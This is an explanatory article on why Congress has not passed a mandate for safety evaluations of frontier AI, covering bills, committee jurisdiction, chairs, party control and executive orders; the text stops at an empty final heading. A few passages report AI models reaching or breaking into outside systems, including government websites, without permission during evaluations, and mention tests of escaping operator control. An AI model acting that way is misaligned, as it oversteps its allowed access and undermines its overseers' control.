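# Why Congress has not passed a law requiring safety evaluations of advanced AI

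## What an evaluation mandate is and how far the bills have got

No federal law in the United States requires developers of the most capable AI systems to have them tested for dangerous abilities. Since 2023, members of Congress from both parties have proposed several such laws, with requirements ranging from outside audits to a full licensing system. As of early December 2026, neither the House nor the Senate has passed one. Developers test their own models, and a federal body also tests some of them, but only with the developer's agreement.

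### Frontier models and dangerous-capability evaluations

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. "General-purpose" means that the same model can do many kinds of work, such as writing software, answering medical questions and summarizing contracts. "Most capable" is too vague for a statute, because a company has to know in advance whether the law covers it. Drafters therefore use a more specific criterion, usually the amount of computation or money used to train the model, or some measure of what it can do. A bill before the U.S. Congress, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), covers any system whose training took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. This rule is easy to apply because a developer can count the operations before anyone has used the model. However, a more efficient training method can produce an equally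 capable model with fewer operations than the threshold.

Other bills let officials decide which models and developers to cover. The law firm Steptoe's *Federal Artificial Intelligence Legislative Tracker* (2026), a list of pending bills, includes an AI Incident Reporting Act under which the Secretary of Commerce would decide which models and developers could pose significant risks to national security and public health. The FRONTIER Act, a House bill from July 2026, sets thresholds that an official can update and groups developers into tiers by size, so that the heaviest duties fall on a handful of companies.

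A dangerous-capability evaluation is a test of whether a model can do serious harm, such as helping to build a weapon, attacking computer systems or escaping its operators' control. Testers often use a version of the model whose safeguards they have switched off or learned to get around. They give it tasks that stand in for the harmful act, such as breaking into a practice network or finding the fault in a laboratory procedure, and compare its results with those of human experts, or of novices working without AI. Success shows that the model has the ability, but failure doesn't rule it out, since better instructions or tools might bring it out. The tests also carry risks. Lau, Frame and colleagues report in *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026) that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, disclosed that September a fourth incident in which a Claude model reached real outside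 systems during a cybersecurity evaluation.

### Five degrees of obligation

Proposals to evaluate frontier models differ mainly in who does the testing and what happens to a developer that refuses. From weakest to strongest, they call for voluntary testing, published safety plans, independent audits, government testing, or government approval before release.

Under voluntary testing, a developer agrees to give outsiders access to a model and can end the arrangement. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a Commerce Department body called the AI Safety Institute until June 2025, tests models this way. In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order calling on developers to submit advanced models for voluntary review, according to *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026). On September 29 the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and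 Nvidia signed an accord with him that commits their companies to independent external auditors, among other things.

"Voluntary" somewhat understates the pressure a government can apply without a new law. Lau and colleagues note that in the month of the executive order, the administration also imposed export controls that forced Anthropic to withdraw a model from public access. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes the administration's current practice as, in effect, approval before release. But a president can drop this practice as easily as he adopted it, and no statute specifies what developers must do.

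A safety-plan law requires a developer to publish a plan for how it will look for and limit dangers. The FRONTIER Act would require this of large developers. It would also require every frontier developer to publish a transparency report when it deploys a new model or substantially changes an old one. A developer can face a penalty for publishing nothing, but it still chooses the tests, runs them and judges the results.

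Independent audits by outsiders can be of two kinds. A compliance audit checks whether the company has followed its own plan, while a risk assessment checks whether the company has the model's dangers under control, whatever the plan says. The FRONTIER Act would require both. Large developers would undergo a compliance audit every year. Very large ones would also have to retain an "independent verification organization", a federally licensed private body that would report on the developer's handling of catastrophic risk at least every six months. If it found that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would refer the model to the Secretary of Commerce. Each violation could cost up to $1 million a day. California adopted a similar system in September 2026 with SB 813, under which a state agency designates verification organizations to assess new frontier models, as IAPP reported in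 *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*.

In government testing, public employees run or direct the evaluation. The 2025 bill quoted above, S. 2938, would have the Department of Energy do this, with fines of at least $1 million a day for developers that did not take part. A developer that took part and handed over what the department asked for could release its model whatever the results. The SAFE AI Act, which three House members published as a discussion draft in December 2026, goes further. Hashim and colleagues report that it would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies deployed them, even internally, and would hold the models to government safety standards. Most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months.

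Under a pre-release approval requirement, a developer may not release a model until a government official approves it. Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, proposed a licensing system of this kind in the MONITOR Act, which he introduced on December 3, 2026, according to a press release carried by Targeted News Service. Representative Ro Khanna, another California Democrat, has called for certification of new models, Semafor reported.

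Several of the 2026 proposals would let the Commerce Secretary block a dangerous model, but most of them would not require approval before release, so a release would go ahead unless the Secretary acted. The FRONTIER Act would allow a provisional order of 45 days on a preliminary determination, and a final order of 90 days on a written finding of imminent catastrophic risk. If the department were short of staff or slow to notice a problem, the model would be released, whereas an approval rule would delay its release until the department approved it.

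An evaluation mandate is a law that requires developers to have their models evaluated and penalizes those that refuse. Requirements for government testing or government approval both qualify. A requirement for an independent audit qualifies only if the auditor must assess the model's dangers, rather than just check compliance. Voluntary testing does not qualify because developers can refuse it, and neither do published safety plans, because no one outside the company has to examine the model.

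### The path of a bill

After a member of either chamber introduces a bill, the chamber refers it to the committee that handles the subject. S. 2938, for example, went to the Senate Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation, according to the official record of the U.S. Congress. Most bills get no further. The committee's chair, who belongs to the majority party, decides which bills receive a markup, the meeting at which members amend a bill and vote on it. A chair who dislikes a bill can block it by leaving it off the schedule. Other members can only press for a date, as Representative Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat, did in August 2026 when he sought a September markup of the FRONTIER Act, according to *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026).

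The majority party's leaders choose which bills reach the House floor, where a simple majority passes them. The main way around the leaders is a discharge petition, which needs signatures from 218 members, a majority of the full House. The minority party can rarely collect that many. In September 2026, some House Democrats who wanted AI safeguards passed before the pre-election recess asked the Republican Speaker, Mike Johnson, to delay the recess, as CBS News reported in *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action*.

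Senate rules also let senators prolong debate on most bills until 60 of the 100 members vote to end it. Republicans began the 119th Congress, the two-year term that opened in January 2025, with 53 seats. To reach 60 votes, united Republicans would need seven other senators, and united Democrats would need 13 Republicans.

A senator can ask the chamber to pass a bill quickly by unanimous consent, without a recorded vote, but the request fails if any senator objects. Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, tried this on September 29, 2026 with his Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act, and Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, objected, according to *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection* (Belmore, 2026). Warner's bill was one of two AI safety bills that Republican senators blocked from fast-track passage that month. A bill blocked this way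 can still pass through the ordinary procedure.

Both chambers must pass the same text. The president then signs or vetoes it, and Congress can override a veto only with a two-thirds vote in each chamber. Bills that have not passed when a Congress ends expire, so every bill now pending will expire in early January 2027 unless it passes in the lame-duck session, the weeks between the November election and the new Congress. Sponsors would have to reintroduce any bill that expired.

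Because the ordinary legislative process is so slow, members often try to attach their proposals to a bill that is almost certain to pass, usually the annual National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA). The fiscal year 2026 NDAA included AI provisions, as Tech Policy Press reported in its *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup*. The House passed its version of the 2027 NDAA on July 22, 2026.

### How often bills become law

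Very few bills become law. In the 118th Congress (2023–2025), members introduced roughly 16,000 bills, and 274 measures became law, a little under 2 percent. This figure somewhat understates success, because the text of a failed bill can still pass as part of a larger one, such as the NDAA. The total also includes thousands of bills that sponsors introduced to state a position, without expecting a vote.

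The law firm Steptoe's selected list of AI measures in the 119th Congress, last updated on August 3, 2026, includes more than 120. Only one had become law by then, the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which addresses sexually exploitative images published without consent. At least eight others had passed one chamber, including the 2027 National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA) and bills on small-business training and children's online safety.

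### The main proposals, 2023 to December 2026

The table includes outlines and drafts as well as formal bills, since some of the most discussed proposals never received a bill number. One is the text that senators of both parties negotiated in September 2026. It would have let the Commerce Secretary demand proof that developers were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm (Reuters, *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks*, 2026) and let the federal government block unsafe models (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026). By the end of the month the talks had stalled with no bill introduced (Everett and Gold, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, 2026). A week later Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, released principles that give the federal government a testing role (Roll Call, *Sen.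 Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework*, 2026).

Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan had a draft of the FRONTIER Act by June 2026, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Obernolte proposed the bill on July 23 with five original cosponsors, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Trahan has since published a revision without him. IAPP's *Congressional stalemates take wind out of US digital policy sails* describes Warner's Secure AI Development Act, which would introduce tests of frontier models before deployment. The SAFE AI Act first appeared as an outline in the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026).

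| Proposal | Main sponsors | Date | Degree of obligation | Furthest stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bipartisan Framework for U.S. AI Act | Sens. Blumenthal (D), Hawley (R) | Sept. 2023 | Government approval | Outline |
| AI Research, Innovation, and Accountability Act (S. 3312) | Sens. Thune (R), Klobuchar (D) | Nov. 2023 | Self-certification and risk reports; no mandate | Committee approval, July 2024 |
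| Future of AI Innovation Act (S. 4178) | Sens. Cantwell (D), Young (R) | Apr. 2024 | Voluntary testing; no mandate | Committee approval, July 2024 |
| Preserving American Dominance in AI Act (S. 5616) | Sens. Romney (R), Reed (D) | Dec. 2024 | Government approval | Introduction |
| AI Risk Evaluation Act (S. 2938) | Sens. Hawley (R), Blumenthal (D) | Sept. 2025 | Government testing | Referral to committee |
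| Secure AI Development Act | Sen. Warner (D) | 2026 | Testing before deployment | Introduction |
| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | Reps. Obernolte (R), Trahan (D) | July 2026 | Independent audit, with power to block | Introduction |
| Senate negotiators' draft | Senators of both parties | Sept. 2026 | Duty of care, with power to block | Unpublished draft |
| Cantwell framework | Sen. Cantwell (D) | Oct. 2026 | Federal testing role | Statement of principles |
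| FRONTIER Act, revised | Rep. Trahan (D) | Late 2026 | Independent audit, with power to block | Published text |
| SAFE AI Act | Reps. Beyer (D), Jacobs (D), Maloy (R) | Nov.–Dec. 2026 | Government testing, with power to block | Discussion draft |
| MONITOR Act | Sen. Schiff (D) | Dec. 2026 | Government approval | Introduction |

The two bills with a committee's approval are the two that would not have forced any developer to submit a model to outside testing.

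The fact that no mandate has passed is weak evidence of any special obstacle, because most bills fail. Five numbered or formally introduced bills go beyond self-certification and voluntary testing: S. 5616, S. 2938, the Secure AI Development Act, H.R. 9925 and the MONITOR Act. If each had the ordinary 2 percent chance of becoming law, and the chances were independent, there would be about a 90 percent chance that all five would fail. About 7 percent of the measures on Steptoe's list had passed one chamber, and at that rate there would be about a 70 percent chance that none of the five would get that far. The MONITOR Act has also had only days to advance.

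None of these bills passed either chamber, which is puzzling because they had advantages that ordinary bills lack. Polls show support for regulation, and in one that Hashim and colleagues cite, voters wanted the next president to back a slowdown of AI. Hawley, a conservative Republican, and Blumenthal, a liberal Democrat, have worked together on the subject since 2023. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reports that in September 2026 they were pressing congressional leaders for a vote on their AI bill. That same month, AI companies disclosed that their models had broken into or probed outside systems, including government websites, without permission. By then, senators of both parties had already backed mandatory testing.

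## The view that divided committees and their chairs are to blame

One explanation for this record is the way Congress divides its work. Its committees match departments and industries that existed long before frontier models, and AI concerns nearly all of them. Senator Chris Van Hollen, a Maryland Democrat, says it touches every standing committee in the Senate (Giella, 2026, *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan*). Several committees can therefore delay a bill or insist on changes to it, but no chair has to finish one, and a chair who does nothing can always say the subject belongs to another committee.

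Another explanation is that committee chairs block these mandates. Chairs control markups, so a single chair who dislikes evaluation mandates can stop every one that comes to the committee. People often confuse this explanation with the one about responsibility being scattered across committees, but the remedies differ. Congress would need a new committee to fix scattered responsibility, and a different chair to get past one who opposes mandates.

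### Which committees have a claim

At least nine committees could claim part of a law on testing frontier models.

| Committee | What it oversees | Its claim on frontier-model testing |
|---|---|---|
| Senate Commerce, Science, and Transportation | Interstate commerce, communications, technology policy, the Commerce Department | CAISI, and rules for companies that sell AI |
| Senate Energy and Natural Resources | The Energy Department and its civilian research | National laboratories that could run the tests |
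| Senate Judiciary | Courts, civil liberties, antitrust, copyright | Developers' liability for harm |
| Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs | The Department of Homeland Security, the organization of government | Defense against cyberattacks, and agencies' own use of AI |
| Senate Armed Services | The Defense Department, nuclear weapons | Military AI, and the annual defense bill |
| Senate Intelligence | The intelligence agencies | Classified information about threats and foreign rivals |
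| House Energy and Commerce | Interstate commerce, consumer protection, public health | Rules for developers, and preemption |
| House Science, Space, and Technology | Civilian research, technical standards | CAISI's methods and budget |
| House Judiciary | Courts, civil liberties, antitrust, copyright | Liability, and the right to sue |

Committees began to act on these claims as soon as AI became prominent. In one week of May 2023, a Senate Judiciary subcommittee heard from OpenAI's chief executive, the Senate Homeland Security committee held a hearing on AI in government, and a House Judiciary subcommittee held its own hearing, according to Roll Call's *Lawmakers suggest agency to supervise artificial intelligence* (2023). *‘It’s got everyone’s attention’*, an account of Congress's early work on AI, reports that a Senate Armed Services subcommittee was also preparing to take up the subject.

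If that account is right, Washington should also move faster on the government's own use of AI, including in defense, than on private companies. This has held up fairly well, since the annual defense bill now regularly includes AI provisions. Supporters of the divided-committees view can cite the defense bill as a case where one committee has clear authority over a subject and therefore finishes its bills. But the simpler explanation, on that account, is that a government can regulate itself far more quickly than it can regulate an industry.

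The House and Senate differ in how they handle a bill that several committees claim. In the House, the Speaker names a primary committee for each bill and can also refer it to others. A bill that created a testing office and let people sue developers could go to the Energy and Commerce, Science, and Judiciary committees. Before bringing a bill to the floor, leaders usually wait until each committee has acted or its chair has waived the claim. The Senate normally refers the whole bill to the committee responsible for its main subject. Other chairs have no formal vote on it in committee, though they can object when a sponsor asks for unanimous consent. The view that divided committees are to blame is therefore stronger for the House than for the Senate, where most proposals for government testing have started.

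### A testing program in one department and a bill in another's committee

For example, S. 2938, the Hawley–Blumenthal bill, would put its testing program in the Energy Department, which runs the laboratories that design nuclear weapons and has long experience with classified research. The Senate referred the bill to the Commerce Committee, presumably because most of its duties fall on companies that develop and sell AI. The Energy and Natural Resources Committee, which oversees the Energy Department, has no formal say at this stage.

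Neither sponsor sits on Commerce. They worked on the subject in Judiciary, where Blumenthal chaired the subcommittee that heard OpenAI's chief executive. He held a follow-up hearing that July at which academics and the founder of an AI company suggested ways to regulate AI, according to IAPP's *US Senate subcommittee explores AI risks, legislative solutions*. The senators who know the bill best therefore cannot amend it or vote on it in committee, and they have little to offer the chair in return for a markup. A year after introducing the bill, they instead wrote to congressional leaders, arguing in a letter obtained by Solender that "industry-led evaluations are not enough."

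This is evidence that the committee system handles AI badly, but not that many committees blocked the bill. Only the Commerce Committee had the bill, and if Commerce had approved it, no other committee would have had to consent before a floor vote.

### What happened in the 118th Congress

The 118th Congress (2023–2025) is the main evidence for the divided-committees view, because Senate leaders wanted to act and had nearly two years to do it. In May 2023, then-Majority Leader Chuck Schumer, a New York Democrat, met with Republicans Mike Rounds and Todd Young and Democrat Martin Heinrich. A source described the four to The Spokesman-Review as an emerging bipartisan group focused on "comprehensive AI legislation". Heinrich gave no timeline and warned of the risk of moving too fast.

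The next month Schumer encouraged committee chairs to start drafting proposals with the senior Republicans on their committees, Good Morning America (2023) reported. He also announced a series of forums at which industry leaders and other experts would teach senators about AI. He thought the technology would change faster than the usual process could respond.

The nine AI Insight Forums, held from September to December 2023, were one way to work across committee divisions, since any senator could attend regardless of committee assignment. One forum dealt with catastrophic risks and another with national security. All were closed to the press and the public. Hickok and Rotenberg (2026) strongly object to this in *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI*. They argue that technology executives got extraordinary access to senators, that the Senate never released a full record,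 and that secrecy contributed to the legislation's failure because outsiders didn't understand the proposals or why Congress needed to act.

Hickok and Rotenberg were defending a position they already held, having asked Schumer to open the meetings in June 2023, before the forums began. Their argument about public understanding is also weak, because committees held open hearings on AI throughout 2023. At the May hearing, the Judiciary chair, Richard Durbin, said he could not recall large corporations coming to "plead with us to regulate them". The forums probably did more harm by using up time. Schumer's group did not publish its conclusions until May 15, 2024, less than six months before the election.

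The four senators published those conclusions as a roadmap, which made recommendations but included no bill. Hickok and Rotenberg complain that it emphasized new funding and contained little about safeguards. The senators encouraged the relevant committees to work out when the law should require frontier models to be evaluated before deployment. They thus returned the central question to the committees eleven months after Schumer had asked the committees to start drafting, and they did not assign it to any one chair.

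The divided-committees view fits the facts best here, because a leader who wanted a law tried the committees, then a process outside them, then the committees again. But it fits poorly with Senate Commerce's approval of several AI bills at once on July 31, 2024, eleven weeks after the roadmap. They included the voluntary-testing bill by Cantwell, then the committee's chair, and S. 3312, the AI Research, Innovation, and Accountability Act, by Republican John Thune and Democrat Amy Klobuchar.

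S. 3312 came closer to regulating frontier AI than any other bill that a committee approved in those two years, although it did not mandate evaluations. Companies that used AI for consequential decisions, such as those about housing or credit, would have had to file transparency reports. Developers of systems for more sensitive uses, such as critical infrastructure, would have had to certify to the Commerce Department that they met its standards. The bill had sponsors from both parties, and a committee approved it in July, but it never got a vote on the Senate floor and expired when the Congress ended in January 2025.

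Bills from other committees also failed after committee approval. The Senate Rules Committee, which handles elections, approved three bills on AI in elections in May 2024, and none became law. Hickok and Rotenberg list bills on deceptive election content, political advertising, high-risk AI and personal data among those that failed despite bipartisan support. Some of these had already passed committee, so overlapping committees can't have stopped those bills.

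In the House, Speaker Mike Johnson and the Democratic leader, Hakeem Jeffries, set up a task force in February 2024 that crossed committee lines. Its 24 members, half from each party, came from 20 committees. Jay Obernolte, who later sponsored the FRONTIER Act, was the chair, and Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, was the co-chair. The task force could not mark up a bill. Its December 2024 report made 89 recommendations and favored an incremental approach in which existing regulators would handle AI within their own sectors, which would keep the work with the existing committees. Even though its members came from many committees, the task force did not propose an evaluation mandate, and its recommendations were more modest than the Senate's testing bills.

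The Preserving American Dominance in AI Act, introduced in December 2024, was the only bill of that Congress that would have required government approval of frontier models. Its sponsors included Mitt Romney, a Utah Republican about to retire, and Jack Reed, the Rhode Island Democrat who chaired Armed Services. Their outline, published that April, left open whether the regulator should be in the Commerce Department, the Energy Department, a body coordinating several agencies, or a new agency. Each choice would have strengthened a different committee's claim to jurisdiction over the bill. The sponsors settled on a new office in Commerce, but when they introduced the bill, about two weeks remained before all pending bills expired, which was too little time for a hearing.

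The 118th Congress offers limited evidence about whether committees block evaluation mandates, because no senator introduced one until near the end of its two years. Scattered responsibility may have discouraged senators from writing one, or slowed those who tried. The April outline offers some support for this, though choosing a department was only one of the decisions it required.

### The 2024 lame-duck session

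After the November 2024 election, supporters of AI legislation had one more chance to pass the bills that Commerce had approved. The practical way to do this was to attach several of them to the defense bill or a spending bill. In a letter that October, more than 60 companies and groups had asked congressional leaders to make the AI Safety Institute (since renamed CAISI) permanent in law by the end of the year. Congress passed a defense bill and a spending bill in December, but neither made the institute permanent.

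Hickok and Rotenberg report that Schumer blamed Senate Republicans for walking away from negotiations on bipartisan AI legislation. They think the secrecy of his forums contributed too. Schumer had an obvious interest in blaming the other party for bills that failed while he was majority leader. Still, his account fits the circumstances. Republicans had just won the Senate and would take over every committee in January, so a Republican senator who disliked the Commerce bills could wait a few weeks and have far more say over the next version.

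In both accounts, the package failed in talks between party leaders after the committee stage. If committees had been the main obstacle, bills that cleared them should have done noticeably better than bills that did not.

Thune's later career supports the same point. He was the Republican who wrote S. 3312, and in January 2025 he became majority leader, with the power to bring an AI bill to the floor. In September 2026 he was still negotiating one with Klobuchar, his cosponsor from 2023, and with Ted Cruz, the new chair of Commerce, according to Stan.

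### What one chair can do

Cruz scheduled a markup on AI before the August 2026 recess and then cancelled it. Stan reports that Cruz wanted to focus on child safety legislation. On August 5 the committee approved measures on children's online safety and Coast Guard promotions, according to a committee release carried by Targeted News Service. By early September Cruz was saying that the committee might hold an AI markup that month.

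On September 16, Cruz held a markup on a different bill. The committee voted 18–10 for his proposal to let people sue officials who pressure broadcasters and online platforms to remove speech, according to Roll Call's *Push to restrict ‘jawboning’ advanced by Senate Commerce panel* (2026). At the same meeting, he committed to putting a related bill by Eric Schmitt, a Missouri Republican, on the agenda for the next markup. Hawley and Blumenthal had been waiting a year for a place on the committee's markup agenda.

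Cruz's speech bill also bears on AI testing. Cantwell, by then the committee's senior Democrat, pointed out that it exempted officials who were enforcing a federal law, but that no federal law set standards for AI. She argued that an Energy Department employee who asked a company to stop its model from explaining how to enrich uranium could face a lawsuit. Cruz disagreed with her reading and promised to work with her on the AI provisions later. The committee voted 15 to 13 against her amendment, which would also have made other changes. If Cantwell was right, the committee had approved a bill that could make informal safety requests legally risky, and it had yet to act on an evaluation mandate.

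The sequence shows that the committee had time for technology bills in August and September and that Cruz chose which ones to take up. But at the end of September he told Everett and Gold that there was no bipartisan agreement on the AI bill, so any markup would have to wait for the lame-duck session, and that this frustrated him. Klobuchar also said the committee would not act before the election.

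His explanation is plausible up to a point. A chair gains little from approving a bill that cannot get 60 votes on the floor, and S. 2938 would have needed Republican support that it may not have had. But Cruz went ahead with his speech bill without agreement between the two parties. That bill had a Democratic cosponsor, Ron Wyden of Oregon, but only three Democrats on the committee voted for it and ten voted no. S. 2938 had a lead sponsor from each party and had not been put to a vote. A markup is one way to find out whether a bill has a majority and to amend it until it does. Republicans held 15 of the committee's 28 seats, so a mandate that all 13 Democrats supported would have needed only two Republican votes to win a majority.

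The minority can also stop a committee's work temporarily. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Cruz: Democrats Block Bipartisan Committee Initiatives* describes a 2026 markup that Democrats boycotted. All nine bills on the agenda were bipartisan, and 23 of the 28 members had sponsored or cosponsored at least one. According to Ted Cruz, the committee's chair, the dispute began when Tammy Duckworth, an Illinois Democrat, asked at short notice to add her own bill to the agenda. He added that she had planned to offer 50 amendments.

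The boycott worked because Senate rules require a majority of a committee's members to be physically present when it sends a bill to the floor. Commerce needs 15 members, the same as its number of Republicans, so Democrats can block a vote by all staying away if even one Republican is absent. Cruz complained that only half the committee had shown up. However, none of the nine bills concerned frontier-model testing, and Democrats have had no reason to boycott a markup of a testing mandate they support.

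A chair has less power over the Senate floor than over his committee. The majority leader can place a new bill directly on the Senate's calendar, and senators can offer a stalled bill as an amendment to another one. That is presumably why Hawley and Blumenthal wrote to the leaders. Cruz could deny S. 2938 a markup, but he could not have kept it from the floor if Thune had wanted it there and 60 senators had been ready to end debate. He could have objected to Warner's bill that month without being a chair.

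In the House, the decisive refusal came from Speaker Johnson. According to Solender, he signaled in mid-September that the House would take no action on AI before its six-week recess, and he argued against overly burdensome rules. He would have kept that position even if every committee claiming jurisdiction had approved a bill that week.

### The dispute over a new committee

By autumn 2026 several Democrats had concluded that Congress needed a new body for AI. Senator Ruben Gallego of Arizona wrote to Thune and Schumer to propose a Senate select committee, which is a committee set up for a particular subject. It would begin work with the new Congress, have members and leaders from both parties, issue subpoenas and recommend legislation (Senator Gallego's office, *Gallego Urges Senate Leadership to Establish Bipartisan Senate Select Committee*). Senator Ben Ray Luján of New Mexico made a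 similar call on September 29, arguing that Congress needed a dedicated institution to keep pace with the technology (Keith, 2026, *Luján Calls for Bipartisan Senate Select Committee on AI*). In the House, Lieu had privately suggested to Democratic leaders that they create a bipartisan select committee if they won the majority.

Democrats won majorities in both chambers, and the proposal became part of the contest to lead them in the Senate. In a letter released on November 19, Senator John Hickenlooper of Colorado asked the two candidates, Schumer and Van Hollen, for a plan they could start on the first day (Senator Hickenlooper's office, 2026). He wanted them to support third-party evaluation of AI and to consider a select committee with enough power and resources to keep up. A day later, the Associated Press's *Senator proposes select committee on AI* (2026) reported that Senate Democrats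 were debating how to set up guardrails quickly in the next Congress.

Van Hollen's reply went further by proposing a joint committee, with members from both chambers, to hear experts and develop bipartisan legislation. According to Giella, he also wanted the Senate to move existing bipartisan bills, require independent evaluation of leading AI companies, and strengthen oversight by the current committees. At a press conference the week before, he had said the Senate "moves like a glacier" compared with the risks of AI. A spokesperson for Schumer answered that Schumer had been working for months with the incoming Democratic committee chairs on an agenda for January.

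Schumer was in effect defending the existing committees, which will soon have Democratic chairs. He also had more reason than Van Hollen to doubt that a special process would help, because he had already run one in 2023. Cruz instead blamed the September delay on the lack of a bipartisan agreement, which a new committee would still have to reach.

A new committee's power would depend on whether it could send bills to the floor. Many select and joint committees can only investigate and recommend. Gallego asked for recommendations, and Hickenlooper wrote that his committee "could complement the work of our other relevant committees". Such a committee would leave Commerce in control of bills like S. 2938, and the Commerce chair could ignore its advice. It would give senators a place to learn and a steady source of publicity, much like the Insight Forums, but with public meetings and the power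 to issue subpoenas.

Congress has sometimes given special committees real power. From 1946 to 1977, a Joint Committee on Atomic Energy handled nuclear bills for both chambers. In 2002, the House formed a nine-member select committee to assemble the bill that created the Department of Homeland Security. A dozen standing committees sent it their recommendations, the select committee settled the differences, and the president signed the law that November, about five months after the committee was formed. That case shows that Congress can pass a law even when many committees claim jurisdiction over it. But the bill also had the support of the president and the agreement of House leaders, which the AI bills of 2026 lacked.

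### Many committees or one chair

The evidence from 2026 suggests that Cruz and the party leaders were more to blame than the number of committees. Only the Commerce Committee had S. 2938, and Cruz, its chair, did not schedule it. No other chair had first demanded jurisdiction over part of the bill. The bill's chances suffered somewhat because it put its program in the Energy Department but went to the Commerce Committee, where its sponsors had no seat, though this would have mattered little under a chair who favored the bill.

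Cruz's chairmanship cannot explain why no law passed in 2023 and 2024, when Cantwell chaired Commerce and Democrats led every other Senate committee. She held a markup and approved the bills before her, but they failed afterward. Chairs and committees also do not explain why members who wanted a law disagreed about what should be in it. Roll Call's *Rush to regulate AI divides Democrats in Congress* (2026) describes a split in June 2026 between Democrats willing to compromise and those who wanted sweeping regulation, and reports that a leading House Democrat had undercut a bipartisan draft. Giving AI to a single committee would not settle that disagreement.

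The division of committees explains some of the delay. It helped persuade Schumer to build a separate process, which took most of a year, and it gave each chair a reason to leave the hardest question to others. Delay matters because unfinished bills expire at the end of each two-year Congress. But divided committees alone would be more likely to produce a late or narrow bill than the actual outcome, in which neither chamber voted on a mandate.

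January 2027 will provide a cleaner test of whether the chairs are to blame, because they will change while the overlapping committees stay as they are, unless Congress creates a new one. Democrats won the House and the Senate, as the law firm Jenner & Block's *Democrats Flip the Senate* notes, so Republicans will lose every chair. Cantwell, who has called for a federal role in testing, is in line to lead Commerce again. If Commerce approves a mandate within a few months, the chair was probably the main obstacle at the committee stage. The bill would still need 60 votes on the Senate floor. Senator Hickenlooper's office puts the Democrats' likely maximum at 56 seats, so at least four Republicans would have to vote for it.

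## The view that the 2024 election and the race with China closed the way

On one view, Donald Trump's victory in November 2024 ruled out an evaluation mandate for as long as he holds office. His term runs until January 2029, so new committee chairs in January 2027 will still face the same president. He can veto a bill, and Congress rarely overrides a veto. Republicans also won both chambers in 2024, so they chose the committee chairs and controlled the floor. A Republican who wanted a mandate had to defy the party's leader to get a vote, and could expect a veto even if the bill passed.

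Trump and his allies oppose mandates on the grounds that the United States is racing China to build the most advanced AI and must not slow its own companies. That argument needs to be tested separately from Trump's influence, because he could have blocked bills for a bad reason, and a good reason could have persuaded members to vote no under any president.

### From Biden's order to the Action Plan

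The federal government has come closest to compulsory testing with *Executive Order 14110* (2023), which President Joe Biden signed on October 30. Biden relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets a president collect information from industry and direct production for national defense. His order told the Commerce Department to require reports from companies that were training, or planned to train, models using more than 10^26 operations, the threshold that S. 2938 later adopted. The reports had to include the results of the companies' safety tests.

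This fell short of an evaluation mandate because no one outside the company had to examine a model, and the company could release it despite alarming test results. The Commerce Department proposed a permanent rule requiring quarterly reports in September 2024 but had not finished it when Biden left office.

The order was also easy to undo. The Republican platform of July 2024 promised to repeal it, and Trump did so on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office. If Congress had written the reporting duty into law, he would have needed both chambers to repeal it, and probably 60 votes in the Senate.

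Vice President JD Vance set out the new approach at an international AI summit in Paris that February. He said that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the AI future and warned that heavy regulation could kill the industry just as it was taking off. The United States declined to sign the summit's declaration.

The Trump administration kept the AI Safety Institute, which Biden's officials had set up in November 2023 inside the Commerce Department's standards agency. OpenAI and Anthropic had agreed in August 2024 to give the institute access to new models before release. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and complained that officials had used national security as a cover for regulation. CAISI would still test American models for cyber and biological dangers, under voluntary agreements with developers. It would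 also assess Chinese models and oppose foreign rules that burdened American companies.

In July 2025 the White House published *Winning the Race: America's AI Action Plan*, which recommended removing federal rules that held AI back. But it also warned that the most powerful systems might soon help people carry out cyberattacks or build biological and nuclear weapons, and it recommended that CAISI evaluate frontier models for these risks in partnership with their developers. The administration wanted the evaluations but did not ask Congress to require them.

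Cruz took up one of the plan's ideas in September 2025 with the SANDBOX Act. According to Biometric Update's *US lawmaker advances new AI regulation bill amid battles over oversight*, a company could apply for a two-year waiver from a federal rule that hindered it if it submitted a plan for limiting harm to health, safety and consumers. Public Citizen, a consumer group, objected that applications would be approved automatically if the agency did not act within 90 days, that extensions could run to ten years, and that the White House science office could overrule an agency's refusal. Cruz replied that a waiver was no "free pass" and that conduct illegal without AI would still be illegal with it.

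That same month Hawley and Blumenthal introduced S. 2938, which would impose new federal rules on AI. The bill went to the Commerce Committee, whose chair had already introduced his own bill to relax such rules, which helps explain why he didn't hurry with theirs.

But the SANDBOX Act suggests that party control did not decide everything. Its sponsor chaired the relevant committee, the White House had recommended the idea, and Republicans held both chambers. It still had not become law by August 2026, when Steptoe listed only the TAKE IT DOWN Act as enacted. Unified control made it easy for Republicans to stop AI bills but helped them much less in passing their own, probably because they still needed 60 votes in the Senate.

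### The turn to voluntary testing in 2026

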